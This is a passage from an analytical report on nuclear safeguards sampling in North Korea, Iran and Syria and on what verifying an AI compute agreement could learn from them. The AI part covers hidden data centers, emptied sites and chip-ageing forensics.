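A mixture of plutonium from different years can mislead an analyst. A sample with equal parts of plutonium from 1989 and 1991 would have had a ratio of about 0.10 in 1992, the same ratio the declaration implied. A swipe that appeared to confirm the 1990 campaign could therefore have contained plutonium from two other campaigns. To detect this, analysts need to compare samples from several places, or separate grains.

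The exact half-life matters less. Albright's article uses an older value of 13.2 years, which would make three-year-old plutonium look about three months too young, an error too small to make one campaign look like three.

### North Korea's explanations

The operators had cleaned the insides of the glove boxes with solvents. In theory, a solvent could have removed more plutonium than americium, making the remaining dust look too old, or the reverse, making it look too young. To check, the IAEA analysed samples from nearby areas where no one had used solvents and found the same kind of inconsistency. Solvents were also a poor explanation for the mismatch in plutonium-240, because cleaning does not separate plutonium isotopes.

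North Korea said that mismatch arose because waste from its 1975 experiment had mixed with newer waste. This could explain odd results from a waste tank, but it is less convincing for glove boxes in a building that North Korea began constructing only around 1987, according to an IAEA history of the programme. North Korea also argued that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation across the reactor. Some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove box measurements.

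Operating records might have settled the dispute, as they largely did in South Africa, but North Korea supplied few of them.

The samples were strong evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not show how much plutonium was missing. The extra plutonium amounted to a few tens of grams at most if it came from the research reactor, but it could have been several kilograms if the operators had unloaded more fuel from the newer reactor. In January 1993 the IAEA told North Korea that it could not exclude additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms".

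Albright based his upper estimate of 6 to 13 kg of plutonium on the amount per tonne of fuel, which came from the isotopes, and the number of tonnes removed, which came from intelligence about the reactor. A United States official said that the reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, perhaps long enough to unload half the fuel or more, so Albright assumed that North Korea had removed 25 to 50 tonnes. At 0.27 to 0.30 kg of plutonium a tonne, that fuel would have contained about 7 to 14 kg, of which a competent plant might recover 90 percent.

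### The request for a special inspection

The missing waste could have narrowed the range, since processing more fuel produces more waste. In the autumn of 1992, IAEA member states began giving the agency information about two possible waste sites at Yongbyon. Early American satellite photographs showed one as a concrete structure with the pattern of round and square holes typical of waste stores at Soviet-supplied research reactors, and later photographs showed it covered with earth and landscaping. The other was a building about 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory. It had two storeys in the early photographs, but workers had since piled earth around the lower storey. Two trenches, possibly for pipes, had once run between the buildings.

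Inspectors had visited the second site in September, before they had this information. They saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control, and they had no equipment for finding a basement. When the IAEA asked to return and take samples below ground, North Korea refused. It said both sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear work, and it objected to the agency's use of intelligence from another country.

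The IAEA replied that its own samples and information from North Korea had already cast doubt on the declaration, and that it could not ignore what it knew about the two sites. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested access to them under a clause of the safeguards agreement that permits special inspections beyond the places open to routine visits. On 25 February the IAEA's Board of Governors declared the access "essential and urgent". North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

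On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the United Nations Security Council. The formal ground was the refusal of access. The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that nuclear material had stayed out of weapons, but it did not state the size of any hidden stock.

Another record was lost in 1994. The IAEA wanted to measure a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the reactor, to find out whether it still held its original fuel from 1986. In May North Korea began unloading the reactor without the arrangements the agency had asked for, and it worked much faster than expected. It offered samples from the storage pond, but the inspectors refused because they would not have known where in the reactor each rod had been. Blix told the Security Council in June that the agency's ability to determine past diversion had been "seriously eroded".

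The dust came from a building that North Korea had declared and opened to inspectors. It showed that undeclared work had taken place there, but it could not have revealed work in a building the inspectors never entered. Albright mentions suspicions that North Korea had first practised in a smaller reprocessing plant, which neither the IAEA nor any intelligence service had found.

### A routine method

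In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2 to make safeguards better at finding undeclared activities. Cooperating countries let inspectors take trial samples at enrichment plants, reactors, reprocessing plants and research centres. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that in most of these trials the samples confirmed what the host had declared, sometimes even when taken several kilometres away. It also reports that a precise measurement of one sample could cost several thousand dollars, so inspectors had to choose carefully what to send for analysis.

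The IAEA concluded that comprehensive safeguards agreements already allowed it to sample at declared sites. To sample elsewhere, it relies on complementary access under the Additional Protocol. According to the IAEA, 144 states had the protocol in force by June 2025.

By September 2021 the IAEA had collected about 15,000 environmental samples from more than 450 locations in 84 countries, and was analysing over 400 a year. According to its summary for 2023, it collected 600 environmental samples that year, along with 565 samples of nuclear material to check the accounts kept of that material. Xinhua reported a total of nearly 1,000 samples for 2025 but did not separate the two kinds.

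Uranium grains are harder to date than the plutonium at Yongbyon. One method measures the thorium-230 that forms as uranium-234 decays, but uranium-234 has a half-life of about 245,000 years. A one-micrometre grain of 90 percent enriched uranium would gain fewer than 4,000 thorium atoms in ten years. The IAEA's laboratory and its partners were still developing ways to date such grains in 2025. Without a date, an inspector who finds highly enriched uranium on a machine cannot tell from the isotopes alone whether it got there before the present owner acquired the machine.

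## Iran and Syria: how long the traces last and what they leave open

Iran relied on this uncertainty in 2003. An opposition group had revealed the year before that the country was building an enrichment site at Natanz. In the spring, inspectors took samples at the pilot plant there before Iran had put any uranium into the enrichment machines. Laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium in the samples. According to an August report by the IAEA (2003), the agency told Iran in June that the particles were inconsistent with its declarations. Iran maintained that it had never enriched uranium. Its officials said the particles had arrived on second-hand equipment from another country, PBS (2003) reported.

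The measurements were consistent with that account, but also with a much worse one, in which Iran had a hidden plant that could make bomb material. The IAEA took more than two years to work out which was closer to the truth.

### Dust on imported machines

Inspectors also wanted samples from Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran acknowledged that the workshop had made parts for centrifuges, the spinning cylinders that enrich uranium gas, but said that its engineers had tested them only by simulation, as the IAEA (2003) reported in June. If the workshop had handled no uranium, it was not a nuclear facility and Iran had no duty to declare it. Iran at first refused sampling. By the time inspectors took swipes in August, Iran had altered the building so much that the IAEA warned the results might be less accurate. The swipes still contained both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium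 particles, according to the IAEA's November report.

In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye Electric with uranium hexafluoride gas in the years up to 2002. The tests accounted for about 1.9 kg of gas missing from a consignment that Iran had imported in 1991, a loss it had previously blamed on leaking cylinders.

Iran said the tests had enriched uranium to only about 1.2 percent. If so, they could not explain the highly enriched particles. In a September resolution, the IAEA Board of Governors (2003) had demanded a full list of the imported parts, including their source, when they arrived and where Iran had kept them. Inspectors compared these parts with ones made in Iran. The imported parts carried particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, while the Iranian parts carried mostly low-enriched uranium. If the particles on the Iranian parts had rubbed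 off the imported ones, the mix on the two sets should have been more similar.

To go further, the IAEA needed a reference sample from the parts' original owner. Iran had bought them through the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme. Pakistan has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no duty to help, but in May 2005 it sent centrifuge parts to the IAEA for swiping. In September the agency reported that the results tended to support Iran's account of most of the highly enriched particles, but it still could not explain all the low-enriched ones.

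A similar dispute arose in Syria, where inspectors in 2008 and 2009 found particles of processed uranium at a small declared research reactor. The uranium was of a type not listed in Syria's inventory. Syria first blamed laboratory reference materials or a transport container, but the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) reports that further samples supported neither explanation. Syria then admitted that its scientists had made tens of grams of a uranium compound without reporting it, using ore concentrate from a plant at Homs. Inspectors sampled the Homs plant in April 2011, found results "not inconsistent" with the new explanation, and returned the matter to routine inspection. In both countries, inspectors could test an explanation only after someone gave them the material it referred to.

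### Sites after a clean-up

Kalaye Electric was one of several places that Iran or Syria altered before inspectors could sample them. Iran processed uranium ore at a pilot plant at Varamin until 2003. It also stored containers in a yard at Turquzabad, which Israel's prime minister identified publicly in 2018. Lavisan-Shian was a military research site in Tehran. In Syria, Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007 and said years later that the building had been a reactor. Marj as-Sultan, near Damascus, was one of three locations that other governments had linked to that building.

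| Place | What the state did first | Year of sampling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric | Renovated the building, 2003 | 2003 | Low-enriched and highly enriched uranium |
| Lavisan-Shian | Razed the site, 2003–04 | 2004 | No nuclear material |
| Varamin | Demolished most buildings, 2004 | 2020 | Processed uranium |
| Turquzabad | Removed the containers, 2018 | 2019 | Processed uranium |
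| Dair Alzour | Cleared and levelled the ruins, 2007 | 2008 | Processed natural uranium |
| Marj as-Sultan | Probably landscaped, 2008 | 2024 | Processed natural uranium |

The longest gaps before sampling are about 16 years. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) describes landscaping and the removal of large containers at the three linked locations shortly after the agency asked to visit them. Syria did not let inspectors take samples there until 2024. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that the samples contained processed uranium, and *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* (Stricker and Sharawi, 2026) identifies the site as Marj as-Sultan.

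Lavisan-Shian is the exception. Iran removed the buildings and much of the soil, and in 2004 the IAEA found no nuclear material in samples of the remaining soil and plants. It cautioned that the razing would have made any traces very difficult to detect. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA assessed that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad were all part of an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. A June resolution of the IAEA Board (2025) recorded the conclusion that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at all three sites.

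The clean samples from Lavisan-Shian were therefore poor evidence that nothing had happened there. Vogt's comparison of a nuclear facility to a kitchen that nobody can fully clean holds up well for buildings left standing, but less well when a state is willing to demolish them and remove the debris. Even demolition does not reliably hide past activity, since inspectors still found uranium at Varamin in 2020 after the buildings there had been demolished.

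Iran rejects the IAEA's conclusions. It says it has declared everything it had to, and has suggested that sabotage by outsiders might explain the particles. Isotopic analysis cannot rule this out, because a grain of uranium planted by a saboteur is identical to one leaked from a facility. The IAEA has to check whether the particles agree with other evidence that a saboteur could not easily have arranged, such as old satellite images of the same yard.

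### How the IAEA identified Syria's reactor

Syria cleared Dair Alzour in the seven weeks after the bombing. Other governments did not tell the IAEA until April 2008 that the building had been a reactor, and inspectors spent one day at the site that June. According to the allegation, Syria had not yet loaded any fuel. Because the reactor would then have made no plutonium or radioactive waste, and its intended fuel was natural uranium, the isotope ratios that had exposed North Korea were of no use. The chemical form of the uranium particles showed only that someone had processed the uranium.

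Syria said the particles must have come from the Israeli missiles. It also pointed out that one sample contained three particles, while four others from within 30 metres contained none. The IAEA replied in 2011 that the shape and distribution of the particles made the missile explanation improbable, but it never established where they came from.

Uneven results like these are to be expected on disturbed ground. If each swipe independently has a one in five chance of picking up a particle, five swipes will all miss about 33 percent of the time (0.8^5), ten will miss about 11 percent of the time, and twenty about 1 percent. A handful of clean swipes from a levelled site is therefore weak evidence that no nuclear material was there. Finding a few particles can also be inconclusive. At Parchin, an Iranian military site, the IAEA found two particles in 2015 that looked like processed natural uranium,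 but decided that two were too few to indicate nuclear work.

The IAEA concluded that the building at Dair Alzour was "very likely" a reactor, mostly from evidence other than the samples. Other governments supplied images from just after the strike, a period that good commercial images did not cover. The supplied images showed a large central hall, heat exchanger shielding and a pond for spent fuel. The building's dimensions resembled those of the reactor at Yongbyon.

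The water system was also evidence, because its pumps could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor. Before the bombing, it had pipes that could supply the building with river water and another pipe that ran from the building back to the river. Syria said that the pumps fed a treatment works about 5 km away, but it connected them to the works only after the bombing.

Satellite images had been available for years before anyone recognised the reactor. Construction began in 2001, and Syria added walls and roof sections to disguise the building's shape. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) quotes Amos Yadlin, then head of Israeli military intelligence, as rating Israel's knowledge of Syria's nuclear work in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100". According to the account the magazine cites, the breakthrough came in March 2007, when Israeli agents entered the Vienna home of the head of Syria's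 atomic energy commission while he was at an IAEA Board meeting and copied photographs of the reactor's interior from his computer.

### Where the uranium went

A reactor needs fuel, but the particles at Dair Alzour did not show where Syria kept it. By January 2013, officials were telling journalists that Syria had hidden 50 tonnes of uranium. Arms Control Wonk's *Assad's Uranium Inventory* (2013) noted that nobody was known to have seen it and that the sources would not say where near Damascus it was.

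The IAEA reached it 13 years later. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and on 17 July 2026 the new authorities wrote to the agency about a site its inspectors had never visited. In August inspectors had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) reports that they found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods, with the rest scrap and waste. Uranium is so dense that 73 tonnes would make a solid block of less than four cubic metres.

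The same disclosure and access let the IAEA answer questions it had been unable to assess in 2011. According to Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026), one of the three linked locations was for processing uranium or making fuel, another for storing construction material, and the third for storage and planned reprocessing. Excavation at Dair Alzour uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The Board then took Syria off its regular agenda, although Farrey told it on Britain's behalf that the origin of the uranium was still unknown (*Syria*, 2026).

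Iran has not made a similar disclosure about Turquzabad. Satellite images showed that some containers left the yard intact in 2018, and the IAEA does not know where they went. It cannot tell whether Iran has used up the undeclared material, mixed it with declared stock or kept it hidden.

Iran's declared uranium now presents the same problem on a larger scale. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent just before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). At 60 percent, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA has been unable to verify the stock since the attacks. Further strikes followed in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed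 in 2025 when Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

If inspectors get back in, swipes will help little in accounting for the missing stock. Iran openly enriched uranium to 60 percent at some of these sites, so inspectors would expect to find 60 percent particles there whether the material is under the rubble or in a tunnel elsewhere. They would have to find the containers and weigh them.

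Sampling could be more useful at a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant in 2025 but has not let inspectors visit, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Clean swipes from its machines would be good evidence that the plant had never run, but enriched particles would not prove that it had, because they might have arrived on equipment from Natanz. The IAEA cannot yet plan a visit because it does not know exactly where the plant is, as The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports.

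### Sampling without an address

Article 9 of the Additional Protocol might let inspectors search for undeclared nuclear work without a specific address. It covers wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect air, water, soil, plants or swipes at a set of places across a region to help them judge whether such work is going on anywhere in it. A state must give access to the places the IAEA chooses or, if it cannot, make every reasonable effort to offer suitable alternatives. The IAEA must first consult the state and get approval from its own Board, which the Board has still not given nearly three decades after the model protocol appeared.

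Hidden nuclear plants are hard to detect from a distance. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that ordinary filters do not stop, but large commercial plants have already put a great deal of it into the atmosphere, and a small plant's emissions would have to stand out against that background. Centrifuges are even harder to detect. The gas inside them is below atmospheric pressure, so a leak mostly lets air in, and any uranium that escapes soon mixes with the natural uranium in dust.

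A grid of air samplers 50 km apart across Iran's 1.65 million square kilometres would need roughly 660 stations. Changing the filters weekly would produce about 34,000 samples a year, more than 50 times what the IAEA collected worldwide in 2023. At $3,000 per analysis, this would cost about $100 million a year for Iran alone, not counting the stations or their guards. A wider grid would be cheaper, but a plume could more easily pass between stations or become too thin to measure.

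Analysts could use wind records to trace an unusual air sample only to a region. Inspectors would then need other information to choose a building, and permission to enter it. Air sampling also works only if a plant is running or ran very recently, so it could not have revealed Syria's unfinished reactor or the fuel rods behind the wall.

In the 1990s the IAEA used a simpler version of the method in Iraq, where it regularly sampled rivers and lakes. Its inspectors worked there under the ceasefire terms and did not need the protocol. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, and Syria has never brought it into force, so Article 9 would not help in either country even if the Board approved the method.

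### How much of the assurance comes from sampling

Without wide-area sampling, the chance of finding a hidden site depends on two things. Suppose a state lets inspectors go wherever they ask. The chance of detection, *d*, is then

*d* = *l* × *s*

where *l* is the chance that inspectors learn of the right place, and *s* is the chance that their samples reveal the work once they are there.

At a declared site, *l* is 100 percent. If *s* is 95 percent, clean samples lower a suspected 10 percent chance of undeclared work there to about half a percent. Sampling can therefore provide most of the assurance about declared sites, especially when a state has had no chance to strip them.

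Suppose *l* is 20 percent for an undeclared site. With the same laboratories, *d* is 19 percent, and a search that finds nothing reduces the 10 percent suspicion only to about 8 percent. Perfect laboratories would make almost no difference, but raising *l* to 60 percent would bring the remaining suspicion below 5 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but the histories of Iran and Syria suggest that *l* is usually the weaker factor. Outside information, rather than swipes, led inspectors to three sites there: an opposition group revealed Natanz, Israel publicly identified Turquzabad, and several governments told the IAEA about Dair Alzour.

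Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, likewise describe nuclear monitoring as inspections backed by states' own satellites and signals intelligence, and credit the combination with keeping the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the time since the Cold War. But governments choose what intelligence to share and when. The IAEA complained that it received the information about Dair Alzour too late, after Israel had used force and Syria had removed much of the evidence.

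Sampling makes the other sources more useful. It pushes secret work out of declared buildings to sites that satellites and informants may notice. And when another government alleges secret work, a few particles can give the IAEA its own evidence. An AI inspectorate could get tips from much the same sources, but whether its inspectors could confirm them would depend on what AI chips leave behind in a building after the operator removes them.

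## A data center of 10,000 chips, running and then emptied

A hypothetical site has 10,000 H100s, which could perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month. At full load the chips alone draw 7 MW, and other processors, network switches and power supplies bring the whole site to between 10 and 15 MW. Its owner builds it without declaring it, trains one model, shuts it down and takes the chips away.

### Construction

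Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public map of large AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, researchers get leads from news, company statements and earlier research, then check them against permits and satellite images. They look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory.

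Cooling gets the most attention. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that it is a good clue to how much power a site consumes. The researchers count the fans and measure them, and a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts the result into cooling capacity. Then

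IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power, gives a rough estimate of the number of chips.

At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow that corresponds to about 212 MW. Other estimates have been less accurate. The model once gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Epoch AI now expects an estimate of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For an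 estimate of 10 MW, that range is about 7 to 14 MW.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed 13 American sites at the map's launch, with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put the map's coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. These figures are not detection rates, because Epoch AI mostly looks for the largest sites first, and the owners of many of them have announced them or applied for permits. A site may be missing from the map because nobody has researched it yet. A government hiding a data center would also not publish a permit for its diesel generators. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss obscure sites, and that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

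The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack clear visual signs. The hypothetical site is well below that size. Ten thousand H100s fit in about 2,000 square metres, so the owner could use an old warehouse, and there would be no cleared land or new roof for a satellite to photograph. The owner would still have to bring in a large power supply and remove the heat.

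Repeated images show construction progress well. The Federation of American Scientists found that construction in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis did not match the companies' announcements. Images do not show the chips, however, and the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that analysts would struggle to determine the number of chips, their type or their power use. Epoch AI's results suggest that this was too pessimistic about power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. Analysts still have to guess the type of chip from the owner's known purchases, and an undeclared owner may have none.

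### Operation

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip comes out as heat, so a running cluster has an operating signature that its owner can disguise but not eliminate. How visible the signature is depends on the cluster's size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines clusters at three scales, measuring their capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100.

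| Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

At the top of this range, an array of cooling towers would look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A site with 100 H100-equivalents would not stand out, because its packaged air-conditioning units are of the same kind that serve 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

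Koopmanschap and Barten also draw on a test by Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program to recognise data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). With so few small sites, a program that finds one in four would still miss all four about 32 percent of the time (0.75^4). The test also does not show where between 3.2 and 10 MW detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that their 10 MW limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

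A search of a whole country also has to avoid false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a scan of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads. The search can also miss real data centers. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. A site larger than the hypothetical one can therefore lack the most useful visual clue, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

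Photographs of cooling equipment show how much computing a site could support, but an analyst needs other evidence to tell whether the site is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for this. A state can keep drones out of its airspace, but it cannot stop satellites from passing overhead.

Electricity records offer a second way to find the site. Most commercial buildings use more power by day than by night, while a training cluster draws a high, almost constant load. At 10 MW, this load is large enough for a utility to notice, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The United States government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. The true number is probably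 higher, because the estimate misses some company-owned and Chinese sites. Finding such a load would give an inspector a reason to visit, but the load alone would not show what the building was doing.

Very little of a training run's data traffic leaves the site. The chips exchange huge amounts of data with one another over an internal network, while outside traffic is mainly occasional transfers, such as downloads of training data. Sensors near the building can pick up vibration from compressors and fans, but someone first has to choose the building, so inspectors might use the sensors to confirm a suspicion, especially about an underground site.

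### Hiding a running site

An owner who expects a search can weaken several of these signals. For example, generating power on site keeps the load out of the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a search could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the larger size difficult to conceal.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) asked in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* whether a state could hide a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules on the seabed, where the water carries away the heat. Companies have already built small data centers of this kind. Microsoft ran a trial off Scotland from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan.

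They found that a running cluster could be very hard to detect. In most coastal waters, the heat would disperse until surface warming was smaller than natural variation. Ordinary satellite cameras and radar cannot see the capsules. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers, but only at fairly short range, and ships, wind farms and pumping stations make a similar sound.

Building the cluster would be much harder to hide. Only a few dozen shipyards could make the pressure vessels, and only a few dozen specialised ships could lay the power cables. Satellites can monitor both the shipyards and the ships. Repairs would also be a problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by hand, for example by reseating a connector. An underwater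 operator would need many spare connections or regular visits from ships.

Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would find it easier to hide a cluster underground or in an ordinary industrial building, where equipment can arrive in normal deliveries. Their results also show that satellites could observe the construction of an underwater site, but that a cable laid before monitoring began would not reveal the site.

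### Shutdown and removal

When the training run ends, the heat and the steady load disappear within hours. The cooling plant remains, as do the chips until the owner moves them. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers of the usual eight-chip design. Each server weighs about 130 kg, so together they weigh about 160 tonnes. If a two-person crew took 15 minutes to disconnect and remove each server, 20 crews could empty the hall in about 16 hours, less than the 24 hours' notice the IAEA usually gives for complementary access.

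Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten, and Teague and colleagues studied data centers under construction or in operation. We have to infer what an inspector could find in an empty one based on how the equipment works.

**Coolant and refrigerant.** Many H100 servers are cooled only by air. In liquid-cooled servers, water mixed with additives such as glycol flows through a metal plate on top of the chip. The liquid never touches the circuits, so a spill would contain additives and perhaps some corroded metal, but no record of the computing. Chillers use refrigerants also common in supermarkets and office buildings. Some operators submerge whole servers in an insulating fluid, and residue from that fluid would be better evidence of computing equipment. But it would not distinguish AI chips from cryptocurrency machines, and an operator worried about leaving this residue could use air cooling.

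Substations and pipework can last for decades, and their size indicates how much power the site could use. At 10 MW in 2,000 square metres, the hall would have received 5 kW per square metre, far more than an office needs. Network cabling would better distinguish AI training from cryptocurrency mining. One published design for 8,192 GPUs uses 292 switches, whereas cryptocurrency machines need to exchange very little data. If the owner left the cable trays, an inspector could reasonably suspect a training cluster. But the crew removing the servers could also take the trays, and neither trays nor transformers would show whether the cluster had ever run.

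**Utility records.** A month at 10 MW uses 7,200 megawatt-hours, about as much as 10,000 American homes. The utility's bills would remain after every machine had been removed, and an inspector could use them to estimate an upper limit on the computing done there. For H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, that limit is roughly 10^25 FLOP. A cryptocurrency mine that had done no AI training could have the same bill. In South Africa, electricity records were convincing because they had to agree with production logs and transfer records kept by other people. An inspector would have no such logs for an undeclared data center, and the host government might control the utility.

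**Discarded parts.** The Llama 3 run had 419 interruptions on 16,384 chips in 54 days. At that rate, 10,000 chips would have about 140 interruptions in 30 days. Fewer parts than that would break, because some interruptions come from software faults and loose connectors. A failed H100 in a waste bin would be excellent evidence that such chips had been on the site. But the owner could easily collect the failed parts, since a few dozen of them are much easier to account for than microscopic dust.

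Disks might hold training data, activity logs or copies of the model. An inspector could learn more about the computing from these than from anything else in the building, so the owner would remove or destroy the disks first. A model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it can be carried out on a single disk. The chips' working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

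Inspectors could therefore tell from the empty hall that someone had installed a large power supply and cooling plant, and possibly that the hall had housed computers. They would have to find the chips to learn more.

### Wear on the transistors

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. Holding it on for a long time traps electric charge in the insulating layer of the gate, which raises the threshold and makes the transistor slightly slower. Engineers call this bias temperature instability. Heat accelerates it, and some of the damage reverses once the voltage is gone.

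Chip designers can build in a sensor for this. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of methods for making chips more reliable, describes the common ring oscillator, an odd number of inverters connected in a loop. An inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so the loop can never settle and its signal keeps flipping at a frequency

*f* = 1 / (2*Nt*)

where *N* is the number of inverters and *t* is the delay in each. As the transistors age, *t* rises and *f* falls.

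Engineers have adapted these sensors to catch dealers who sell used chips as new. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) describes a design that puts two oscillators on a chip, one always running and the other seldom used. A difference in frequency suggests that the chip has been in service. The accuracy is low because no two oscillators are identical when new. If use slowed one by 1 percent and new pairs already differed by as much as 2 percent, the comparison could not reliably show whether the chip had been used.

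Most chips have no such sensor. Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020), in *Silicon Dating*, looked for wear in ordinary memory cells instead. Each cell consists of two inverters that hold each other in one of two states, representing a 1 or a 0. When the power comes on, the inverter whose transistor has the lower threshold usually determines the cell's starting value. A cell that has held a 1 for months has aged on one side and becomes more likely to start up as a 0. Software tends to store more 0s than 1s, so a used chip's memory gradually becomes biased towards starting up as 1s.

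The researchers artificially aged small microcontrollers and used the measurements to model 1,000 new and 1,000 used chips. When the analyst did not know what software had run, the method correctly classified 72.9 percent of the chips as new or used if the used ones had the equivalent of about five months' service, and 84.1 percent if they had five years'. When the analyst knew the software, the figures rose to 82.8 and 92.0 percent. The wear was still detectable after the chips had gone six weeks without power, although accuracy fell by about 7 percent.

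The method is better at detecting whether a chip has been used than at measuring how long. More than 60 percent of the five-year change happened in the first 4.6 months, so it is hard to tell one year of service from three. Williams and colleagues also estimate that a chip must run for about a month before the test does better than chance, so the test would barely work for a 30-day training run.

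*Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) reports much better results, also on microcontrollers. Its test used memory cells chosen for their sensitivity to ageing, and after only nine days of ageing its false acceptance and false rejection rates were both below 1 in 10,000. Such tests work best when the analyst has a record of the chip from when it was new, which removes uncertainty about its original state. An AI agreement could require manufacturers to make these records, but they would not help with chips already sold.

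These accuracy figures may not apply to an H100. The microcontrollers in *Silicon Dating* had 512 bytes of memory, while an H100 has about 50 megabytes of cache. That gives an analyst far more cells to count, and an inspector could also pool results from many chips. But training constantly changes what the cache holds, and the method did worst on data with a more even mix of 1s and 0s. Its accuracy on stored text was between 64 and 70 percent. Analysts might also have trouble reading a GPU's cells before the chip overwrites them at start-up.

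### Whether the wear records the computation

In one kind of chip, wear can reveal specific data. In *Pentimento*, Drewes, Althoff and colleagues (2023) studied field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose owners can rewire them for different tasks. They held random 1s and 0s on 64 wire routes in a new chip for 200 hours and measured how long signals took to travel along each route. The delay drifted in one direction on routes that had held a 1 and in the other on routes that had held a 0. On routes with a normal delay of 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), the shift was only 1 or 2 picoseconds, but that was enough to distinguish the 1s from the 0s.

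The researchers then repeated the measurement on FPGAs rented from Amazon, which may have been in use for up to four years. On routes of the same length, the shift was at most about 0.2 picoseconds. They could still distinguish the values, and they argue that a customer could recover a previous customer's data after Amazon had wiped the chip.

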